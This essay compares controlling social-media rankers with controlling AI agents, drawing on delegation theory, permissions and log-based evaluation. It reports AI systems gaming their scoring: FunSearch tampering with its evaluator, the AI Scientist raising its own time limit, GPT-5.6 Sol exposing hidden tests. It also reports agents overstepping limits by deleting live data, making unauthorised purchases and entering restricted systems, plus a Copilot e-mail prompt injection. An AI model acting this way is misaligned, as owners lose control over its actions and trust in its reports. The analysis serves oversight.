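One explanation is that a capable model can often pass the tests by writing a program that works, so it has less need for shortcuts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) ran five models through text games that record cheating. In most of them, cheating became more common as the games became harder, which fits this explanation. If so, greater ability would reduce cheating on a given task. But owners also give larger tasks to more capable models, so they may not see less cheating overall.

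*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that some reward hacking is unavoidable whenever the evaluation measures fewer things than the owner cares about. It builds on a 1991 result in economics, in which Holmström and Milgrom proved that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards those that are easy to measure. The argument covers Facebook's feed as well as agents, but the paper also claims that the problem grows without bound in agents. This theoretical result gives an owner good reason to expect a gap between score and aim, but it can't be used to predict how large the gap will be for a particular shop's party planner.

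### When the system can write code

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers who saw it happen. In several, the system had only a short list of actions. One program learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players score points by hitting targets on the course. It steered in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but its scores averaged 20% higher than human players' scores.

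A fixed action set did not prevent this, but it can make such a fault easier to repair. Researchers working with the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller to hold plasma steady in a fusion reactor by adjusting magnetic coils. It succeeded partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which strained the machine in a way no engineer would have accepted. Because the controller chose from a fixed list of coils, the researchers could remove those coils from the list and train it again, and the strain went away.

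Google DeepMind's FunSearch had no comparable list. It uses a language model to write candidate programs for solving a mathematical problem, and a separate evaluator to run and score them. It improved on a 20-year-old result in combinatorics, but some of its programs raised their scores by interfering with the scoring. They changed the evaluator's variables, or returned the wrong type of number so that the scoring code behaved oddly. In one case FunSearch found the correct answer in memory and changed it to make it easier to match. Alex Novikov, who worked on the system, told Dharna and colleagues that asking a language model for code seemed "particularly prone to reward hacking", probably more so than asking for more restricted output.

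The AI Scientist is closer to an agent in the sense used here. It proposes research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. Its designers gave it two hours for each run of its code. When one experiment reached the limit, the system changed the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. In another run, it added a command that made the script restart itself repeatedly until it crashed. A time limit works as a control on a system that cannot edit it, but this limit was in code that the system could rewrite.

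The twenty-six stories were chosen because they surprised people, so they cannot show how often such things happen. Some of the people telling them also have a stake in them. Jeff Clune, who co-wrote the collection, worked on the AI Scientist. Still, the stories show that a program can change the computer that runs it, including the part that computes its score. Tools extend this influence beyond the computer. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) points out that an agent that calls search engines and databases during training influences the sources from which its reward is calculated. A feed ranker can influence what users click, but it cannot tamper with the click count.

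Cheating affected the measurement when METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or breaks the rules of the task. In one case, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

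| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest of METR's three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, and they differ only in what METR counted as a success. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It reports detecting cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

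An owner could respond by lowering the reward for cheating, much as Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. That cut worked because a ranker cannot hide an angry reaction from the program that counts it. But an agent can lose reward only for cheating that someone detects, so the new proxy is "no detected cheating". METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

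### Stating aims in words

An agent's owner can state its aim in words, such as "favour posts that start a friendly conversation, and don't reward people for picking fights", in the text that the model receives at every step. Feed owners could not do this, because no weight in a feed's formula expresses such an instruction.

Prohibitions can be just as broad. In the invented example, the instruction "Never contact anyone for the customer without asking her first" covers every message the system might write, including ones nobody has imagined, so the owner can restrict actions without being able to list them. An instruction can also set conditions on an action. Whether "Don't order the cake until the customer has agreed to the price" permits an order depends on what happened earlier in the conversation, which a score for a single item would not reflect.

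In a ranking system, a weight of zero gives a reaction no credit on any post, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the code. An instruction to an AI agent makes some actions less likely, but nobody can calculate by how much, because the agent's next step also depends on the model's training and everything else the model receives.

The owner also controls only part of the objective. A shop that rents a model can write the model's instructions, but the developer chose the rewards used to train it. If the model learned from those rewards to pass tests by any means, the shop's instructions have to counteract that training.

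An agent that reads e-mail receives the sender's words in the same text as its owner's instructions, so other people can add to that text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which testers sent an e-mail containing malicious instructions. The instructions entered the agent's context, and the testers extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge. Publishers could not rewrite Facebook's weights, though they could exploit them by posting angrier material.

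### How well instructions hold

The text-game experiments in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* give some of the more direct evidence. Instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and prompts that put the model under stress made little difference. When a model kept a memory from one game to the next, cheating tended to recur once it had started. An agent that works on long tasks keeps a similar record, so an early breach could make later ones more likely even though the owner's instruction is still in place. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. If so, owners can use instructions to reduce cheating, but they can also weaken an instruction by accident when they reword it.

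Experiments with games may not carry over to ordinary work. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. It scores each on *overreach* (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and *deception* (what it did to avoid detection). Of its 44 incidents, 25 involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

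The database cannot give a failure rate, since nobody counted the tasks that went well. Its sources also affect what it contains. Eighteen incidents come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 solutions they had judged to be cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models, though Anthropic may simply have published more than its competitors. Companies reported the other two anonymously. METR adds that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. However, it left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and the cases it included show that capable models sometimes knowingly act against a user's intention.

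The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, includes reported cases of agents acting against an explicit limit set by the owner or user. A coding agent from Replit reportedly ran destructive commands during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and data from a live system was lost. OpenAI's Operator agent reportedly made an unauthorised purchase of $31.43 despite a safety protocol. Both entries rest on outside reports, and neither includes the number of other agents that respected a similar limit.

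In other cases the agent did only what someone had allowed. Mint reports that Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, used Meta's Muse agent to sell a keyboard in September 2026. The agent accepted an offer of $600 and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb had expected it to ask him before accepting an offer, but later realised that he had set its permission to "Always". He had in effect authorised the sale, but had misunderstood what the setting covered. Meta said that Muse had not breached its privacy controls and promised to make the prompt clearer.

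Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* discusses agents that were built to find security flaws and broke into real systems. People who study these incidents disagree about whether the fault lies mainly in what people ask for or in what agents do with the request. Mitchell, whom the magazine interviewed, thinks the phrase "going rogue" hides human decisions: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, points out that the agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised when those routes seemed useful.

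If Mitchell is right, owners could avoid much of the trouble by asking for the right thing and withholding dangerous tools, but Hobbhahn's view implies that a careful request may not be enough. The keyboard sale fits Mitchell's view, while an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, also described by Mint, fits Hobbhahn's better. An internal model with the harmless task of researching public statistics had trouble finding them, then went into non-public parts of an Australian government service without permission. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had accessed personal information. The difficulty of the task may have mattered, as it did in the text games.

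Instructions are least effective when the owner does not know that one is needed. In July 2026 the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that he had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for testing on his own computer. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up command, which emptied the users table. The command deleted real data because the project's settings listed the live database's address as that of the test database. Clearing a test database after a test is normal practice, and an instruction to leave the live database alone might not have helped, because the settings identified it as the test one. An account without permission to delete live data would have blocked the command regardless of the settings.

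## Can an owner still rule out actions in advance?

An owner can rule out an action before the model chooses anything, for example by giving an agent an account that cannot delete live data. Feed owners do the same with filters.

A filter removes a post from the pool of candidates, and so from every slate. With 1,000 candidates and 10 positions, each post appears in 1% of the possible slates, so removing one post rules out about 9.6 × 10²⁷ slates without anyone having to inspect them.

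Removal is also more reliable than demotion. When Facebook halved posts' scores, the highest-scoring ones stayed at the top, but a post removed from the pool can't be ranked at all. A classifier may still miss a harmful post or remove a harmless one, but the owner can find the mistake by looking at the post, and one correction fixes it in every slate.

### Delegation

Economists study the same arrangement under the name *delegation*. A firm lets its staff choose equipment, or a health service lets doctors choose treatments, because they know more about each case. Their goals also differ slightly from those of the firm or health service, so it limits their options. Economists call the party that sets the limits the *principal* and the party that chooses within them the *agent*. Since "agent" has another meaning in AI, *owner* and *chooser* are clearer.

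Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024), in *Simple Delegated Choice*, give a version with a list of separate actions, like the posts in a feed. Action *i* is worth v_i to the owner. The owner doesn't know v_i, only how likely each possible amount is, but the chooser sees it exactly. The chooser also has a bias b_i for or against the action, and the owner knows this bias. The owner picks a menu A, and the chooser takes the action on it with the highest total:

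choice(A) = the action *i* in A with the largest v_i + b_i

The owner wants the menu that makes the average value of the chosen action as high as possible.

A ranker fits the role of the chooser because it has predictions about each user that the owner never looks at, and it chooses by proxy score, which is true value plus an error. That error is the bias. In the invented social media example, the bias is 1 for posts A and C, −1 for post B and 29 for the messages to the user's friends.

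Khodabakhsh and colleagues study a simple menu that allows every action whose bias is at most some threshold *t*. In the app, any threshold from 1 up to just under 29 keeps the posts and removes the messages. When a firm's staff choose equipment that the firm pays for, their bias towards a machine is its price, so the threshold is a budget.

Suppose a firm needs one of three machines. The operator cares only about usefulness, while the firm cares about usefulness minus price. The figures are invented and in thousands of dollars.

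| Machine | Price (the operator's bias) | Usefulness | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Standard | 4 | 10 if it suits the job, 5 if not | 6 or 1 |
| Luxury | 9 | 12 | 3 |

The standard machine suits half of all jobs, and only the operator knows which ones. Without a budget, the operator always takes the luxury machine, and the firm gets 3. With a budget of 2, the operator has to take the basic machine, and the firm gets 4. With a budget of 4, the operator takes the standard machine when it suits the job and the basic one when it doesn't. The firm then gets 6 on half the jobs and 4 on the rest, an average of 5, which is the most it could get even if it knew everything the operator knows.

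Budgets don't always work as well as the best possible menu of allowed actions. Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that if the actions' values vary independently, the best threshold gives the owner at least a third of what that menu would give. Finding the best menu can take impractically long when there are many actions, but the owner never has to compare more thresholds than there are actions.

The guarantee compares a threshold with the best menu, which may itself be poor. In one of the paper's examples, each action has a one in *n* chance of being worth nearly 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, and the chooser is so biased that it always takes the same action. With ten actions, the owner gets about 0.1 on average from any menu, but would get about 0.65 by seeing the values and choosing the action directly. Owners of rankers rarely face a gap this large, since they can usually reduce the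 bias by changing the weights.

The model also allows one action that the owner cannot remove from the menu. If its value is fixed, the guarantee still holds. If its value is uncertain, the guarantee fails, and with many actions the best threshold may give only a tiny fraction of what the best menu would. This happens only when the best menu depends on actions with very large and very rare values.

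### When the owner cannot write the menu

To use this theory, an owner needs a list of actions and an estimate of the bias towards each. The owner of a feed has the list, and can estimate the biases by comparing the proxy with other evidence, as Facebook's data scientists did for the angry reaction. The owner of an agent that writes e-mails has no such list, and can't estimate how strongly the agent will favour an e-mail it has not yet written.

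Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, call the assumption of a known bias unrealistic for AI systems. In their model the owner is unsure of the chooser's beliefs, its aims and its *reach*, meaning the options it has. They prove that an owner who is willing to hand over every possible decision must expect that, on learning the chooser's preferences, they would agree with nearly all of them. An owner who hands over only one kind of decision can accept more disagreement.

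One example is a bet on rain. Someone who thinks rain is 50% likely consults a forecaster who is far too cautious, giving 60% on days when it always rains and 40% on days when it never does. Whatever the bet costs, letting the forecaster decide whether to take it is on average at least as good as deciding alone. Yet a forecaster who gives 60% would refuse a bet that costs 90 cents and pays a dollar, although anyone who knew how cautious the forecaster was would accept it. By the same reasoning, a shop can let an agent order cakes without trusting it with the accounts.

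Some owners can control choices they can't list. Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, consider an owner who doesn't know what options the chooser has but can check the characteristics of the one it picks. Their motivating case is a regulator deciding which mergers to allow. Suppose a firm could carry out either of two mergers, and the regulator wants the highest total benefit. The first would give the firm 10 and take 2 from consumers, a total of 8. The second would give the firm 6 and consumers 4, a total of 10. If the regulator allows any merger with a positive total, the firm picks the first. If the regulator allows only mergers that don't harm consumers, the firm has to pick the second, which has the higher total.

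Under the stricter rule, the regulator would have blocked a gain of 8 without any benefit if the first merger was the only one available. Armstrong and Vickers show that the best rule in this model forbids some good projects, in the hope that the chooser will pick a better one.

A shop that forbids its agent from placing orders over $100 also sets a rule about characteristics, which covers orders that nobody has listed. But the regulator in the model can see what a merger is worth to each side before approving it, while a program that checks an e-mail usually can't determine what the message is worth.

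An owner may also have no idea which situations will arise. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) models this case. The right action is a number between 0 and 1 that only the chooser knows, and the chooser always wants a number higher by a fixed bias. The owner's loss is the squared difference between the right number and the chosen one, and the owner judges each rule by its worst case. With a fixed menu, the owner can do no better than to allow every action if the bias is at most ½, and only the action ½ if the bias is larger.

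An owner can do better by drawing the menu at random than by fixing it. With a bias of exactly ½, the best fixed menu has a worst-case loss of ¼. If the owner instead allows only the action ¼ with probability ⅓, and any action from ½ to 1 otherwise, the worst-case average loss falls to 3/16, because the two menus do badly in different situations. The best random rule still works when the owner knows only an upper limit on the bias, which is more realistic for AI. However, the result covers decisions about one number, such as how much to spend, and few of an agent's decisions are of that kind.

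Limits can also work when nothing is known about the chooser's aims. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who decides which patients get a risky treatment using predictions from an AI system that may be trying to help or to harm. Suppose that 25% of patients need the treatment, and that without the AI the designer would treat nobody. If the designer gives the AI only one fact about each patient, and that fact separates 1% of them from the rest, the AI can cause at most 1% of patients to receive the treatment wrongly, even if it is hostile, and can help at most 1%. Letting the AI influence a larger share improves the best case and worsens the worst case.

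### Permissions

Permissions limit an agent as Fudenberg and Liang's designer limits the AI. A shop that gives its party-planning agent $300 to spend can lose no more than $300 through the agent's payments, whatever the model's training rewarded. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes a common form of permission, the *allow-list*, as a short written list of the systems and data an agent may access and the actions it may take.

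Suppose that the planner writes `order_cake(bakery="Corner Bakery", size="large", price=85)`. Before the order goes out, programs outside the model check it in four ways.

1. *Allowed tools.* The shop has connected a cake search, an ordering tool and an e-mail tool. The ordering tool is on the list, so the call continues. A call to a refund tool would stop at this point, however the model worded it.
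2. *Scoped credentials.* A credential is a digital key that one program presents to another. The planner's key opens this customer's account until the end of the day. It allows new orders but not changes to her saved card.
3. *Permitted sites.* A network filter allows connections only to addresses that the shop has listed, and the bakery's address is among them.
4. *Spending cap.* The planner has already spent $240 of its $300. The cake would bring the total to $325, so the payment service refuses.

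The planner then receives the refusal and can look for a smaller cake.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues for making such a decision at every tool call instead of once when the agent starts. A valid key shows that the agent may use a system, but not that this particular use is legitimate. Suppose the planner's key opened every customer's account. If a customer asked the planner for her neighbour's address, the shop's database would accept the key and return the address, although the customer had no right to it. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem. To prevent it, the check has to cover who asked for the action, what task they delegated and which record the call refers to.

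Spending caps have the most support from economic theory. Kleiner (2026), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, notes that economists have used delegation models to explain why managers have spending caps and why regulators set price ceilings. He also examines when one budget should cover several decisions. In his example, a chooser sets two amounts and wants each to be higher than the owner does by the same margin. If the margin is large and the owner limits each amount separately, the owner should leave the chooser no freedom. The owner does better by fixing the total and letting the chooser divide it, because a chooser who wants both amounts raised equally has no reason to divide the total badly.

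The shop could likewise fix $300 for the whole party and let the planner divide it between the cake and the balloons. This wouldn't help much if the planner favoured expensive cakes in particular. The shop would also need to cap total spending, not just each order, since an agent limited to $50 per order can still spend $5,000 on 100 orders.

### One general tool

Even a short list of tools is not very informative if one of them runs code. Suppose the shop doesn't want its planner to send e-mail, so it removes the e-mail tool but keeps the code runner. The planner can still send the same message by running a few lines of code that connect to a mail server.

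A browser causes a similar problem. The shop may permit a website because it sells balloons, but the site may also have a public review page where the agent could post the customer's address. A list of permitted sites doesn't restrict what the agent does on them. Even a request to read a page can disclose information, since the agent can put a customer's name in the URL.

Owners who connect their agents to other people's tools have even more to check. Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public code that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, or about 11,000 a month. A growing share of these tools take actions instead of only looking things up.

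A single action that the owner cannot forbid can break the guarantee that Khodabakhsh and colleagues proved. A code runner gives an agent any number of such actions, and nobody knows their values or the agent's biases towards them. The owner's best response is to restrict the environment where the code runs. A *sandbox* is an isolated computer, or an isolated part of one, with only the keys and connections that the owner adds. A program cannot send an e-mail from a sandbox without a network connection.

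The agent's credentials then matter more than its list of tools. The coding agent that emptied Bruno Lemos's users table needed only ordinary tools and an account that could delete live data.

### Harmless permissions that combine

An agent that may both read customer files and send e-mail can send a customer's file to a stranger. An owner who reviews the permissions one at a time could still reasonably approve both, because reading a file discloses nothing to outsiders and sending e-mail does no harm if the messages contain nothing private.

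Combinations of individually harmless actions are a larger problem for agents than for feeds. A slate of harmless posts is usually harmless, but an agent routinely combines actions by using the result of one as the input to the next. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with the number of permissions. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Since the 1970s, security engineers have followed the principle of *least privilege*, which gives each person or program only the permissions its task requires. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that this is not enough for agents, because they can combine one another's permissions. For example, a support agent might read customer files and write a weekly summary to a shared folder, while a marketing agent reads the folder and sends newsletters. Neither agent can both read the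 files and send e-mail, but private details could still pass from the files through the folder into a newsletter.

Parisel proposes a way to find such routes before anyone switches the agents on. He draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something that the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. He keeps the arrow only if their permissions reach far enough apart in the company. To measure this, he arranges the company's systems in a tree, with the whole company at the top, departments below it and teams below them. The distance between two systems is

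distance = F × 2^−(2D+1)

where D is the level of the smallest unit that contains both systems (0 for the whole company, 1 for a department) and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with how sensitive the systems are. Two systems in different departments are therefore between 0.5 and 1 apart, and two in different teams of the same department are between 0.125 and 0.25 apart. The owner chooses the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.4, an arrow remains only if the two agents' permissions span different departments. Parisel then treats each agent as if it could also do whatever the agents along its arrows can do.

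If the marketing agent can read the marketing department's figures and the support agent can write to the support department's records, information can pass from those figures to those records through a folder the two agents share. An owner who reviewed each agent's permissions separately would miss this connection.

An arrow means only that one agent could influence another, whether or not any data has moved. The method probably also marks many harmless arrangements, since it would mark any two agents that work in different departments and can communicate. Parisel demonstrates it on an illustrative company, so it is unclear how many real problems it would find.

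Agents that can approve requests or change settings are harder to analyse because their permissions may grow. Parisel cites Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's result that it is generally difficult to decide whether someone could eventually acquire a given right, unless the permission system is restricted. Surapani and colleagues list seven requirements for authorising agents. They single out limits on the combined effect of permitted actions as a requirement that existing systems do not meet.

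An owner can block some combinations of actions with a rule about order. For example, once the planner has read a customer's file, it may send e-mail only to that customer. This stops it from e-mailing the file to a stranger, but it also stops it from e-mailing the bakery if the file says a guest can't eat gluten.

### Can permissions restore a fixed action set?

One could reply that the owner of an agent is in much the same position as the owner of a feed. The harness carries out only what the permissions allow, so the owner can narrow the permissions until every remaining action can be listed. Suppose the planner may order one of 40 cakes, in one of three sizes, for delivery on one of seven days, and may send the customer one of five prepared e-mails. That leaves 840 possible orders and five messages, and the owner can check each cake and message individually, as a feed's owner can check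 posts.

This is correct for such a narrow agent, which is a borderline case between a ranker and an agent, but not for permissions in general. Parisel's method also starts from a finite list, in which each entry pairs a system with an operation, such as writing to the mail system. But that entry covers every e-mail anyone could write, so a list of permissions, like a list of tools, specifies only kinds of action.

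The narrow planner is also less useful, because it cannot ask a bakery whether it could make a Mickey Mouse cake with rice flour, or write a script to compare delivery times. Much of an agent's benefit comes from what Herrmann and colleagues call its reach, and permissions reduce reach. The owner in Armstrong and Vickers' model accepts a similar loss by forbidding some good projects.

Some of an agent's access, however, does not make it more useful. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which agents could pick a tool with more access than they needed, even though a more limited one was enough. Six of the 11 agents picked the broader tool in more than 30% of cases. In those cases, the owner could have withheld it and the agent could still have done the task. The result is also a reason not to leave the choice of tool to the agent.

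Ruling out actions in advance is difficult because the access an agent needs changes from task to task, and a permission that one party doesn't need may be essential for another. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* proposes making access part of the agent's planning. Each plan would carry a penalty for any new access it requires and a continuing penalty for access that the agent holds but doesn't use. The agent could give access back, and a program outside the model would make sure that the access then ends. The penalties are only part of an objective, though, so an agent could still choose broad access if it found a way to score well with it.

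*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) goes further and treats every tool the model can see as one it already has access to. It proposes hiding risky tools until the task requires them and the agent has authorisation to use them. In the party example, the payment tool would appear only after the customer had agreed to the price. If she agrees by pressing a button, an ordinary program can verify it. If she writes "sounds lovely, let's do it", a language model has to decide whether she meant the price or the theme, so the permission is only as reliable as that model's interpretation.

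### How firms set permissions

Most of the 2026 figures on what firms do come from surveys by companies that sell security software, and these companies benefit if firms believe their controls are inadequate. The surveys also rely on what managers know and are willing to admit.

Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells such software, and published the results in August. According to IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope*, 65% reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope, and 29.2% of those reported a measurable effect, such as exposed data or a financial loss. That is about 19% of all firms surveyed, or around 38. The 19% is more informative than the 65%, because "outside its intended scope" could mean anything from an unnecessary search to a deleted database.

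Nearly half of the firms (48.5%) were very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% set up agents with least privilege. Some firms must therefore be confident without having taken the step that would justify it. About a third (34.2%) check whether an action is authorised when the agent attempts it, as Surapani and colleagues recommend. Another 37.6% rely on periodic reviews and 21.3% on permissions granted in advance.

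Lists of approved connections also need upkeep. Cequence reported in its own summary that 14% of firms let agents connect without restriction to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to software. Most of the others had an approved list, but only 49% of those had a team that regularly maintained it. Cequence also reported that firms had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, often without removing the agents' keys.

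A survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, which Help Net Security covered, found a similar gap between what firms believe and what they do. The article quotes an executive of the security company Illumio, which suggests that Illumio sponsored the survey. Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But only a quarter named defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the smallest share for any control. Instructions and constraints built into the AI ranked near the top.

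Raghu Nandakumara, the Illumio executive, told Help Net Security that firms put off restricting a new agent because it is hard to define what it should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the work that made it useful. They plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." Illumio has a product to sell, but this explanation fits the theory, since a restriction inconveniences the owner immediately, while the owner may never notice the harm it prevents. He advises starting with the agent that can reach the most valuable data, writing down the three or four things it needs to do, and limiting it to those.

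Firms often don't give agents their own identities. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 43% of firms let agents use a shared or generic account, 36% give an agent its own identity, and 31% let it work under an employee's identity, with some firms doing more than one of these. A shared account needs every permission that any of its agents requires, so each agent has more access than its own task needs. An agent with an employee's identity can do whatever that employee can do, including things unrelated to its task.

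Okta, which sells identity software, surveyed more than 300 security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). Fewer than half could confidently say what their agents could access or were authorised to do. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that only 8% of respondents believed their agents never exceeded their intended permissions.

These surveys are better evidence that owners neglect permissions than that permissions fail. Many of the agents that strayed may never have had a strict limit, and no survey compares firms with strict limits to similar firms without them. Limits can also fail. METR reported that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, despite limits meant to isolate them.

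## Can an owner still test and review what the system will do?

Owners test a system before release to find harmful actions that their limits allow, and review its behaviour afterwards to find the ones the tests missed. A ranker's owner can do much of the testing without showing the new version to anyone, because the old version's logs already contain many of the choices the new one would make. The alternative is to try each version on real users, which *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) describes as an expensive cycle of trial and error, with tests that last weeks.

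### Estimating a new ranking from old logs

A *policy*, in this literature, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would do from logs that an older policy produced. A log records how people reacted to the items they saw, but the new policy would show a different mix of items, so the average click rate in the log is the wrong number. *Inverse propensity scoring*, the standard method, corrects the mix by giving each logged event a weight:

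estimate = (1/n) × Σ [ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ) ] × rᵢ

Here n is the number of logged events, and Σ means the sum over them. In event i, xᵢ is the situation (who the user is, for example), aᵢ is the item the old policy showed, and rᵢ is the result, 1 for a click and 0 for no click. π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the old policy chooses that item in that situation, and π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the new policy does.

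Suppose the old policy showed item A 80% of the time and item B 20% of the time. Users clicked on A 5% of the time and on B 10% of the time, and the new policy would swap the two shares. A log of 1,000 events then looks like this:

| Item | Times shown | Clicks | Old share | New share | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 40 | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 10 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 20% | 80% | 4 | 80 |

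Each click on B counts four times, because the new policy would show B four times as often. The weighted clicks add up to 90, so the estimated click rate is 90/1,000 = 0.09, compared with 0.06 in the log. A direct calculation gives the same answer: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.09.

This works only if the old policy chose partly at random and the owner recorded the probability of each choice. If the old ranker always showed A to teenagers and B to adults, the log has no data on how teenagers react to B, and reweighting the log can't replace that data.

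### Actions missing from the log

*Common support* means that every action the new policy might take also had a nonzero probability under the old policy. In symbols, whenever π(a | x) > 0, π₀(a | x) > 0.

Suppose the new policy would show A 20% of the time, B 50% and a new item, C, 30%. The old policy never showed C, so the weight of C is 0.3/0, which is undefined. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) gives a similar example with three actions, where the weight of the unlogged one is "N/A".

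The formula still produces an estimate because it adds up only logged events, and none of them include C. A now has a weight of 0.25 and B a weight of 2.5, so the weighted clicks are 10 + 50 = 60 and the estimate is 0.06. If users would click on C 20% of the time, the true rate is 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.12, twice the estimate. The missing 0.06 is C's share multiplied by its click rate. In general, according to Saito and Joachims, the estimate is off by the sum of these products over all unlogged actions.

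The estimate would be 0.06 whatever C's click rate was, which makes the new policy look worse than it is, and the owner may reject a good idea. If the owner estimates complaints instead, the same gap makes the new policy look safer than it is, because the estimate would not change even if every viewer of C complained.

An owner can at least measure the gap. When the log covers every choice the new policy can make, the weights average about 1, as in the table, where (800 × 0.25 + 200 × 4)/1,000 = 1. When the new policy includes C, they average (800 × 0.25 + 200 × 2.5)/1,000 = 0.7. The 0.3 shortfall is the share of the new policy's choices that the log doesn't cover.

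The owner of a feed can also prevent the gap by picking an item at random on a small share of requests, which Swaminathan and colleagues describe as a common practice. If the ranker picks at random from 1,000 candidates on 1% of requests, each candidate appears on average at least once in every 100,000 requests. Users will see a few dull posts, but none that the owner knows to be harmful, because it has already removed those.

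### Whole slates and new items

Filling ten positions from 1,000 candidates gives about 9.6 × 10²⁹ possible slates. Even a log of a billion slates will seldom contain the one that a new policy would choose, unless that policy is very similar to the one that produced the log. When Saito and Joachims raised the number of single-item actions from 10 to 5,000 and kept the amount of data the same, the mean squared error of inverse propensity scoring grew more than 300-fold.

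Swaminathan and colleagues get round this by assuming that the value of a slate is the sum of separate contributions, one for each item in its position. Nobody observes the contributions, only the total for the page, but the totals can be enough to work out an unseen page. Suppose these are average clicks per view on a page with two positions:

| Top item | Second item | Clicks per view |
|---|---|---|
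| A | C | 0.10 |
| A | D | 0.12 |
| B | C | 0.15 |
| B | D | not in the log |

Replacing C with D under A adds 0.02. If contributions simply add up, the same replacement under B also adds 0.02, so the unseen page should get 0.17.

Their *pseudoinverse estimator* applies this idea to large logs. In the simplest case, a news page where both policies fill each section independently of the others, it replaces the product of the sections' weights with a sum:

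- inverse propensity scoring: w₁ × w₂ × … × w_k
- pseudoinverse estimator: w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k − k + 1

If the new policy is twice as likely as the old to have put each of ten articles where it appeared, multiplying the ten ratios gives a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while the sum gives 20 − 10 + 1 = 11, so a single page no longer dominates the estimate. The data required grows with the number of positions times the number of candidates instead of the number of slates. In a feed of this size, that product is 10,000. On a search engine's data, with two measures of user satisfaction with the whole page, the pseudoinverse estimator was the most accurate of the log-based methods at moderate amounts of data.

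This test has to assume that the items on a page don't affect one another. It would score ten dieting posts, each harmless alone, as the sum of ten harmless values, so it would miss the combined harm that owners write rules about whole slates to prevent.

Saito and Joachims make a different assumption for items that are not in the log. They describe each item by an *embedding*, a set of features such as a film's genre, and weight the features instead of the items. Suppose A is a cooking post and B and C are about sport. The old policy showed sport 20% of the time and the new one would show it 80% of the time, so sport gets a weight of 4 and cooking 0.25. The estimate is again 0.09 and now includes C.

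This is correct if users click on C as often as on B. If they click on C 20% of the time, the true rate is still 0.12. The method therefore requires that the log cover every feature the new policy would show, and that the features account for everything about an item that affects the result. Saito and Joachims concede that the second condition is hard to verify in practice, and show that when it fails, the error tends to grow as the new policy differs more from the old one.

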